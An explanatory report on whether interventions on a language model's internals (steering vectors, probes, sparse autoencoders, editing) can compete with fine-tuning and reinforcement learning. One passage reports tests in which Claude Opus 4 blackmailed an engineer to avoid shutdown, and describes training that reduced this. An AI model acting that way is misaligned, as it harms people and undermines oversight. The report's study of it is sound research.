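# Will control of AI models through their internals become competitive with training?

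## Two ways to change a model's behaviour, and what would count as competitive

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then adapt it to answer questions, refuse certain requests or reason through mathematics. They do nearly all of this adaptation through further training or written instructions. A second family of methods, which this report calls control through internals, has grown out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. These methods find where a model represents a concept or fact and intervene there. Whether they can come to match training is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on which methods are included and what "match" means. "Control" here means shaping behaviour, and is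 distinct from the field called AI control, which guards against models that resist oversight.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and its input text, so they change with every token.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each token separately. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, which holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. If a layer receives the vector x, it adds its output F(x), so the next layer receives x + F(x). In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 numbers. After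 the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. Because layers only add to the stream, anything added from outside also stays there for later layers to read.

Interpretability researchers have found that many concepts, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in this space of activations. They call this the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not hold for every concept or layer. Control through internals only requires it to hold well enough, in enough places, for an intervention to have a predictable effect.

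### Prompting and the forms of training

Prompting changes the model's input and leaves its weights alone. A developer writes a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before whatever the user types, or supplies a few examples of the wanted behaviour. The change takes effect at once and disappears when someone deletes the text. Its weakness is that results can shift with the phrasing of the instruction or the order of the examples.

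Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, usually improves performance on the target task. It also needs a lot of memory and computing time, and it can damage abilities that the examples do not exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

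LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. The rank r, the width of the thin matrices, is typically between 1 and 64. How much quality is lost depends on the task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects earlier comparisons. Across more than 100 tasks on one small model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, a rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction-following but not for continued training on new text.

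Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer directly. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each an advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning seems to need few trainable parameters.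 *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA did about as well as updating all the weights, even at minimal rank.

### How a steering vector works

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. In the simplest method, the developer runs the model on two contrasting texts, records the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracts one recording from the other. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, did this with the words "Love" and "Hate". When they added the difference to the activations as the model continued "I hate you because", the continuation was affectionate.

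One pair of texts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs:

v = mean activation on texts that show the behaviour − mean activation on texts that show its opposite

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h′ is what the later layers receive instead, and α is the strength, which the developer sets by hand. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction.

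Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and a developer wanted courteous answers. Two courteous texts give the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (3, 2). Two curt texts give (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (2, 1). A new prompt produces h = (0, 3), and the developer adds αv to it. With α = 1 the model continues from (2, 4), and with α = 0.5 from (1, 3.5). With α = −1, which should make the model more curt, it continues from (−2, 2). With α = 10 it continues from (20, 13), which is so far from the activations of the example texts that the later layers may not process it sensibly.

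The same toy model shows where side effects come from. Suppose the later layers use the first number as a measure of courtesy and the second as a sign that the text is a business letter. If the courteous examples happened to include more business letters than the other examples, v raises both numbers, and the steered model drifts towards writing business letters. Using closely matched texts reduces this problem. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the two versions differed only in the final answer letter. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which steers a model from one word to another, builds its contrasts from overlapping lists of clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it includes "money" and "finance" in both lists, so only the remaining clues distinguish the two words.

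### Features, probes, edits and unlearning

Adjusting single neurons is a poor way to control a model, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that is meant to avoid this problem. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a very long list, and the items that stand for a recognisable concept are called features. A developer can then turn one feature up or down, which amounts to steering with a vector from the SAE.

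A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. It typically computes w·h + c and converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that the statement the model is processing is true. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes detect correlations. A probe can therefore read a property well even if the model doesn't use that property. Researchers still turn probes into steering vectors. For example, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains a probe on 50 positive and 50 negative texts and steers with its weight vector w.

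Model editing is a targeted change to a few weights, meant to alter one fact or association, such as which city a landmark is in, and leave everything else as it was. Unlearning is meant to make a trained model lose specified knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Researchers can attempt unlearning through training, by training against the unwanted answers, or through the model's internals, by acting on the place that holds the knowledge. A model can stop giving an answer without having lost the knowledge behind it, so researchers use a relearning test, in which they train the model a little further and check whether the knowledge comes back.

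### Where the two families meet

The line between acting on activations and changing weights looks sharp, and in one important case it vanishes. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where the bias b is a list of learned numbers that the layer adds whatever the input. Steering at its output gives

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv).

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a different bias. In the toy example, adding (2, 1) to the output of a layer whose bias is (0.5, 0) has the same effect as setting the bias to (2.5, 1). Turner and colleagues had already used the term "virtual bias terms", and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe steering, LoRA and full tuning of a layer with one formula. The table shows their parameter counts for a single square matrix of width 4,096.

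| Method | What it adds to the layer's output | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | αv, the same for every input | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | BAx, which depends on the input | 65,536 |
| Full tuning of matrix and bias | ΔWx + Δb, which depends on the input | 16,781,312 |

A rank-one LoRA sits just above the top row. It adds a fixed direction multiplied by a number it computes from the input, so it is a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token.

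A steering vector trained by gradient descent is therefore a very small fine-tune, but the equivalence is exact only if the vector is added at every token of every text. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs only after the user's prompt, which a fixed bias cannot do. The location also matters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) derives that a bias inside a layer, before its non-linear step, receives a different gradient from a vector added to the stream. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained richer interventions, which depend on the activation they modify. These came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04 per cent of the parameters, but the paper also shows that the two methods can express different functions. Where a layer turns x into x + F(x), tuning its output weights can reweight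 F(x) but must leave x unchanged, whereas steering after the layer acts on the whole sum. Training both together beat either alone by up to 3.8 per cent.

Prompting, like the other two methods, changes a model's behaviour through its activations. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), the researchers took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that fine-tuning had made give way to biasing cues in the prompt, and subtracted the original model's mean activation from that of the fine-tuned one. Adding the difference to the original model at a single early layer raised its rate of giving way from 0.18 to 0.87. A second vector, computed from the effect of putting eight generic turns of dialogue before the prompt, raised the rate to between 0.53 and 0.62, depending on the layer. A random vector of similar length had no effect. So fine-tuning and longer prompts each work partly by moving activations in a fairly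 constant direction.

### Three grades of control through internals

Because the border is blurred, it helps to sort the methods by how much training they contain.

*Interventions read off the model* take their values from a measurement. They include mean differences, SAE features and probe directions. Probe directions count because a probe is trained to read the activations correctly, regardless of what the model then writes. Rank-one fact edits are a borderline case because they locate a fact by experiment but search for its new value by gradient descent.

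*Learned interventions* have the same form, a vector or a small function applied to activations, but gradient descent sets their values based on the model's output. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four small models and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer on school and competition mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the school problems rose from 1 per cent to 70 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when they trained all its weights. On the competition problems, one of the Qwen models scored 51 per cent with vectors and 44 per cent with full training.

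*Guided training* uses knowledge of a model's internals to shape the data, the loss or the reward, and produces an ordinary trained model. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, for example, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) compared the model's activations on its own answer to each training question with its activations on the reference answer. They pushed the middle layer's activations along that difference during fine-tuning, but not at test time. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 64.1 per cent on the school mathematics set GSM8K, compared with 59.1 after plain fine-tuning and 54.8 when random vectors replaced the real ones. The gains were much less consistent elsewhere. On a Llama model they averaged 0.23 points across four datasets, apparently because the best layer differs between model families.

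The same forecast can be true on one of these grades and false on another, as an experiment on image generation clearly shows. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took six image models that others had improved by reinforcement learning and measured how much of the improvement they could reproduce by adding a fixed set of vectors to each original model. They obtained one set by averaging the difference in activations between the improved and original models, and another by using gradient descent to fit the vectors until the steered model's predictions matched the improved model's. Both sets were the same size and were added in the same places. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects the prompt asked for, the averaged vectors recovered 12 per cent of the gain and the fitted vectors 96 per cent. On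 rendering written text, the figures were 22 and 94 per cent.

The prediction that steering would match reinforcement learning is nearly right for these models if learned interventions count as steering, but badly wrong if the vector has to be read off the model instead of learned. A sceptic could also count the learned vectors as a success for training, just with fewer parameters. In the main experiment, both kinds of vector also required a model that someone had already trained. Meral and colleagues removed that dependence in a further run, in which reinforcement learning adjusted only the vectors and slightly exceeded the original gains on two rewards. However, this makes the method more like training.

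Results in language models are similar, but they show the limits more clearly. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) recovered over 85 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks with one learned vector per layer. When the task was to imitate a teacher that differed more from the original model, full training did best, LoRA came second and the vectors came last. Fixed vectors also did poorly close to the output, where few layers remain to adapt their constant effect to the context. The image models show the same weakness when the task is to learn something new. For six fictional people whom the model could not draw, fitted vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of what fine-tuning achieved, and a LoRA of equal size recovered more. Constant vectors seem well suited to bringing out abilities a model already has.

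Guided training is itself a form of training, so it makes sense to compare it with training that ignores the model's internals, rather than with training as a whole. Forecasters have to specify which comparison they mean.

### Five tests of competitiveness

A method is competitive with training on a task if a developer who had mastered both would have no strong reason to choose training. Ostermann and colleagues use the published literature to grade adaptation methods on eight criteria, including specificity, data efficiency and reversibility. They deliberately leave out differences in raw performance, which a developer would look at first. Five tests cover most of what would matter to a developer choosing between a method and training.

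**Strength of the intended effect** is whether, and how reliably, the model does what the developer wants. A single measurement of it is not very informative, because a developer can nearly always get a stronger effect by increasing α.

**Side effects** are losses of fluency, ability or safety that come with the change. Xu and colleagues measured strength and side effects on a common scale. For each question they took two matched answers, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. They measured the model's preference by the difference between its losses on the two answers, and its utility, meaning its ability to produce any sensible answer, by the total probability it assigned to the pair. As they increased the strength of the change, preference rose and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and then declined. Steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes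 all followed this pattern. A fair comparison therefore holds side effects equal and measures how far each method shifts the model's behaviour.

**Generalisation to new inputs.** The evidence is mixed. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The effect of fine-tuning did not carry over to open-ended questions, but the effect of their steering vector did. However, *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which steering gave inconsistent results outside the conditions that produced the vector, especially when steering several behaviours at once.

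**Data and compute.** Panickssery and colleagues made a steering vector in under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Fine-tuning therefore used more than four times as much GPU time, but both amounts are small. The difference matters to someone who needs thousands of variants, but hardly at all to a laboratory that makes one change and serves it to millions of users. The comparison should also include the search for a good layer and strength for the vector.

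**Durability.** A change may have to survive long conversations, hostile users, later rounds of training, or people who have downloaded the weights. Ostermann and colleagues consider it an advantage that steering can be switched off at will. That is true for a temporary change of tone, but it disqualifies steering as a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with public weights, because anyone can run the model without the steering vector. Writing the vector into a bias term makes it part of the model file, though further training may still undo it.

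Steering also has to compete with prompting, which is the first thing people try because developers train their models heavily to follow instructions. A steering method that beats the unmodified model may still lose to a one-sentence prompt, and this has generally happened on AxBench, a benchmark for making models bring up a given concept. The results of Panickssery and colleagues on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 show how much the baseline matters. For a preference for immediate over delayed reward, the average probability of the matching answer was 0.49 without intervention, 0.66 with the steering vector, 0.81 with a system prompt alone, and 0.94 with both. For hallucination, the vector raised the score from 0.54 to 0.78, while the prompt had no effect.

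Steering also cannot be relied on to save much memory or computing time compared with a prompt. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) calculates the overhead of each for a typical model with seven billion parameters. When the context is about 4,000 tokens long, a 100-token instruction increases the memory needed for the context by about 2.5 per cent, and a vector increases it by 0.02 per cent. Both percentages shrink as the context grows, and either method adds well under 1 per cent to computing time.

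Prompting is less effective in some cases. It depends on a model that follows instructions. Turner and colleagues report that on OPT, an older model not trained to follow instructions, a prompt against toxic language raised the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, while steering lowered it to 0.112. Users can also talk a model out of its instructions, and Stanford NLP describes a learned steering method that withstood such attacks when the aim was to suppress a concept. Prompting is barely competitive for unlearning, because instructing a model not to discuss a subject leaves the knowledge in its weights.

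## The view that training will stay ahead

Developers change their models mainly by training them, and some people expect this to continue. They accept that steering and editing can work, but argue that training will usually give a better result for the same effort, even as interpretability improves.

The case that training will stay ahead has four premises. First, fine-tuning optimises the wanted behaviour directly and can use every weight. Second, interventions on activations can make only some of the changes that fine-tuning can, so with enough data they cannot do better. Third, SAEs and similar tools lose information when they rewrite activations. Fourth, training improves with data and computing power, which developers buy anyway, whereas interpretation has needed human insight. Most of these arguments come from critics of interpretability, although they were often disputing the field's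 claims about safety rather than its value for shaping behaviour. Within the field, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report "mounting concern" in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much of its work has had no practical impact, though they blame the way the field evaluates its work more than a lack of methods.

### Aiming at the outcome directly

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) wrote that whatever people want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". Fine-tuning makes this plausible because it trains the model directly on the answers the developer wants. A developer who works through the internals has to find a concept, check that the model uses it and choose an intervention, and any of these steps can go wrong.

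Most of Segerie's examples follow this pattern. One team found and removed the neurons behind an image classifier's biases. Segerie asked what would have happened if they had just added pictures of black women to the training data, which a generative model could supply in large numbers. Another team located directions inside a language model that predicted whether it was saying something false, but didn't try the obvious baseline of fine-tuning the model. Segerie also doubted that steering vectors offered much beyond prompt engineering, though he later said he had been overconfident about this.

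Most of Segerie's essay is about detecting deception, so it bears only partly on control. One sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, agreed with much of the essay but thought Segerie had wrongly extended his pessimism about reverse-engineering models to all work on their internals. Richard Ngo objected in a comment that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough before it happens. His objection is a fair defence of funding the research, but it gives no reason to expect steering in particular to catch up with training.

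The premise about direct optimisation is sound, but it doesn't cleanly separate training from control through internals, because gradient descent also sets the values of learned interventions. The premise does count against interventions read directly from the model, which did far worse than learned ones in Meral and colleagues' image-generation experiment.

### Does the larger family always win?

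The second premise is a piece of mathematics. Let T be the set of all models a developer could reach by changing the weights, and S the set reachable by some kind of intervention on activations. Let R(f) be the average loss of model f on the inputs it will meet in use. If S lies inside T, then

min R(f) over T ≤ min R(f) over S,

because the best model in S is also in T. A constant vector added at every token meets the condition, since it amounts to a change of bias.

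Richer interventions may not meet it. Adila and colleagues compared small changes to the input of a feed-forward layer with small changes to its weights. The effects had the same form, except that changing the weights gave one extra term, from the layer's output matrix. At that point in the model, fine-tuning can therefore do what steering does and more. Steering after the layer also acts on the part of the residual stream that bypasses it, which tuning the layer cannot change. This part can be substantial, since in one Llama model the feed-forward output made up only 40 to 70 per cent of the magnitude of each block's output. However, the proof covers a single layer, and full fine-tuning might reach the same result by changing attention or other layers. In practice, the effects that steering and fine-tuning can produce seem to overlap heavily. When Adila and colleagues trained weights and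 interventions together without further constraints, both learned much the same directions, and the combination barely beat either one alone.

The inequality also concerns the best model in each set, whereas a developer gets the model that a limited number of examples can identify. In linear regression the cost of this is easy to calculate. For a family with k adjustable numbers, fitted by least squares to n examples whose labels have noise of variance σ², the expected error above the unavoidable minimum is

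b² + σ²k/n,

where b² is the error of the family's best member. Suppose the large family has 1,000 adjustable numbers and contains the right answer, so b² = 0. The small one has 10 and can only get within b² = 0.1. Let σ² = 1. With 2,000 examples the large family's error is 0.5 and the small one's is 0.105. With 20,000 examples the large family wins, by 0.05 to about 0.1. They cross at 9,900 examples.

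The premise fails when data are scarce, because the larger family fits the noise. This formula can't locate the crossing point for a language model, because fine-tuning starts from a model that is already good and usually stays near it, so it overfits far less than its billions of weights would suggest. A developer who is short of data can also choose a small family by training a low-rank LoRA. To do better than that LoRA, interpretability has to supply a better-chosen small family, one that comes close to the right answer with very few parameters.

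Such cases exist, but they seem to be uncommon. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with simple baselines. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that the SAE classifiers did not consistently beat the baselines, even under difficult conditions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* does cite one success by another team. When there were few labelled examples, switching off SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns.

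Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has pointed to a harder kind of scarcity, in which no available data separate the unwanted concept from the wanted one. He and his colleagues worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They inspected its features and removed those related to gender, without any labelled examples that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that interpretability could solve harder versions that almost no other technique could. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would come up much if developers put as much effort into making data as into interpretability. They disagree about whether a developer can nearly always obtain the missing data, which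 seems likely for most everyday changes of behaviour.

### What sparse autoencoders lose

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use SAEs for a practical task, recognising when a user intends harm, even if the request includes a jailbreak (text designed to get a model past its refusals).

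The team used layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from a collection of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. Four jailbreaks disguised some of the harmful prompts. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

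The baseline was a linear probe on the activations. The team measured it by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. They expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts and worse on the new jailbreaks, because it could learn patterns that happened to accompany harm in the training set. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should have been less likely to learn such patterns.

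Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect everywhere. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, it fitted the training set and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to see how much relevant information the reconstruction had lost.

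| Measurement | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New collections and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Performance lost when the probe reads the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Performance lost with an SAE further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts and about 20 times larger on unfamiliar ones, where a developer would most want help. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent. They paused fundamental SAE research and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. Nanda, a member of the team, later explained that they also did so because attempts at other tasks, including unlearning, had failed and the few successes seemed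 niche. The regular-expression case was one of these niche successes, since a concept that simple is probably easy for an SAE to capture.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. An early classifier relied on a feature for question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data, which presumably improved the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws.

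The experiment is limited evidence about control. It tested detection, and a direction that detects a behaviour well may steer it badly. The winning method also read the model's activations, though Marks argues that a probe used purely as a classifier involves no interpretation and should count as an ordinary baseline. He adds that even a perfect SAE might have lost. The result supports the narrower claim that labelled examples and direct optimisation beat a list of concepts compiled without the task in mind.

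How much the lost information matters for steering depends on the method. An activation can be written as h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is what it misses. Replacing h with an edited ĥ discards e, while adding a feature's direction to h keeps e and leaves only the risks that the direction is wrong or that the SAE has no feature for the concept. Vectors made by averaging activations don't involve an SAE. Side effects can still be severe. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, turning up the features behind refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

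*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* includes a rough estimate of how accurate a full replacement would have to be. One sceptic estimates that an account explaining less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, describes a model no better than GPT-3.5, so the missing 2 per cent could include everything that made GPT-4 worth studying. Nanda found this compelling but replied that much of the difference probably lies in a few crucial places, and that explaining one important part of a model may be enough. It probably is enough for someone who wants to change one behaviour.

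### Buying progress

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that human understanding can keep up with models. Interpretability researchers want an account of terabytes of weights that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. A short account has to leave out edge cases, which are often where the risks lie.

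They back this with a list of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers worked intensively for months to find the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, uses for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's behaviour. Segerie also cites researcher Stephen Casper's complaint that interpretability scales badly because it relies too much on people. On this view, training has no comparable bottleneck, since a developer can add examples and computing time. Christopher Potts, who answers the sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls a moderate version of this attitude "wait and see".

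However, Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay in the magazine AI Frontiers only partly supports the view that training will stay ahead. They reject the attempt to explain models neuron by neuron, but they recommend representation engineering, a form of control through internals that strengthens or suppresses patterns found across many neurons. They credit it with making models more honest and removing dangerous knowledge. Their argument that models are too complex to explain also has little force against this method, because a developer can add a useful vector without being able to explain the model.

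Interpretation also doesn't always need a person. Gradient descent trains SAEs on unlabelled text, and Smith and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of the features and then test them. Interpretation did take a lot of human insight up to 2025, but of the four premises, this is the one most likely to weaken as AI takes over more research.

### Training methods are improving too

Steering has to catch up with training methods that are themselves improving. In 2025 Anthropic put models into fictional dilemmas in which, for instance, an AI system could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Its own model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how changes to the training data reduced such behaviour in Claude models.

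The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the transcripts in which the model behaved well. This had little effect. Training worked much better when the model reasoned openly about its values in the example answers. They then tried a quite different set of examples, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

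| Examples used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour across three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind, in larger quantity | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

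The advice examples matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though they only showed the model talking to a user and the test required it to act for itself. They also gave the best overall score on a broader automated audit. The model had revised each answer in the examples to fit *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character and values it intends for Claude. When the researchers left out that revision, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

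Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well also carried over to test scenarios that the texts did not describe. In a separate experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. On a smaller model, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve results on the audit, so it mainly made the problem harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar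 scenarios, so their scores are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere than the scores of later models, which had not.

These results strengthen the case for training but weaken two of its premises. Training directly on the target behaviour worked less well than training on something less direct, because a handful of test scenarios doesn't represent good conduct in general. Progress also required more than data and computing power: researchers needed a theory of what the model had failed to learn, and many rounds of trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict what the same training will do in a new setting.

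## The view that control through internals will catch up

Developers who cannot predict how training will carry over to new settings have reason to want a more direct method, and some researchers expect control through internals to provide one. They point to early experiments in which very crude interventions worked, and to recent evidence that models' internals are easier to read than the field had thought. They also argue that training can act only on what its graders see, and that more data won't fix this.

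### A conjecture from a maze

In 2023, Alex Turner proposed the algebraic value editing conjecture, shortly before he and his colleagues published their work on steering language models. The conjecture holds that developers can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" with simple arithmetic on activations and no retraining. Alignment-relevant properties are those that affect whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Turner's example was a "niceness vector", made from prompts that invite nice and not-nice answers. In March 2023 he put the odds of something like this working in language models at 65 per cent. At that point he had reported results only from a network that guides a mouse through mazes.

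The network had 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach cheese, which they always placed within the top-right 5×5 squares. It learned to head for the top right as well as for the cheese, so the two tendencies could conflict when the cheese was elsewhere.

Turner's team put the mouse on its starting square, ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference in activations halfway through the network, a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse often ignored the cheese. This is trivial on the starting square, where the subtraction restores the activations of a maze without cheese, but it wasn't guaranteed to work on the other squares.

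Turner computed a second vector by comparing a normal maze with a version in which the mouse could get closer to the top-right corner. Adding the difference drew the mouse towards the corner. A vector computed in one maze often worked in another, though vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to the middle of a large one. Adding both vectors at once had roughly the sum of their separate effects. The cheese vector clearly worked in 12 of 14 related networks, which had been trained with the cheese confined to regions of other sizes. In one of the remaining two the result was ambiguous, and in the other the mouse never went out of its way for cheese.

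Composition made the result exciting. Suppose a developer had ten vectors that combined without interfering with each other, and could add or subtract each at two strengths or leave it out. The developer could then make 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, versions of one model without training.

However, the vectors mostly failed when Turner reversed their signs. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did little to keep it out of the corner. Turner wrote that he did not know why. In one maze, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the sister network trained on a 6×6 region, but not in the original network.

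One reader suggested that the top-right vector changes the network's perception rather than its goal. On this view, adding the vector creates the illusion of a path to the corner, but subtracting it does nothing if the network sees no path there. Another reader replied that the network probably uses the path to compute a general attraction to the corner, and that subtracting this attraction should still have an effect. The difference matters for the conjecture because a vector that works by giving a model a false belief may produce the right behaviour in tests but the wrong behaviour wherever that belief has other consequences.

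Better evidence has since come from language models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers represented 171 emotion concepts as directions and found that these directions affect the model's behaviour. So the arithmetic works for many concepts in a capable model, but it is much less clear whether it can change a model's values as deeply as Turner hoped.

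### Are models easier to read than they looked?

Turner found his second vector because a colleague had noticed a quirk in the network's behavior. If developers could read a model's internals, they could look up the part they wanted to change. Most researchers gave up on reading single neurons because each one seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

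In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

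Cammarata attributes the change to more modern models and better tools. One tool looked only at the text before each word, so it missed that a neuron for the Titanic was often detecting that "boat" came next. He also thinks that many neurons that look mixed have simply grown by association. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. With modern improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

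Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He works at Goodfire, which develops techniques to understand, audit and edit neural networks, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Goodfire benefits commercially if customers believe that models are readable, so outside replication is more important.

His colleagues have published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model could use a description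 to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. The descriptions also helped a model write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens did.

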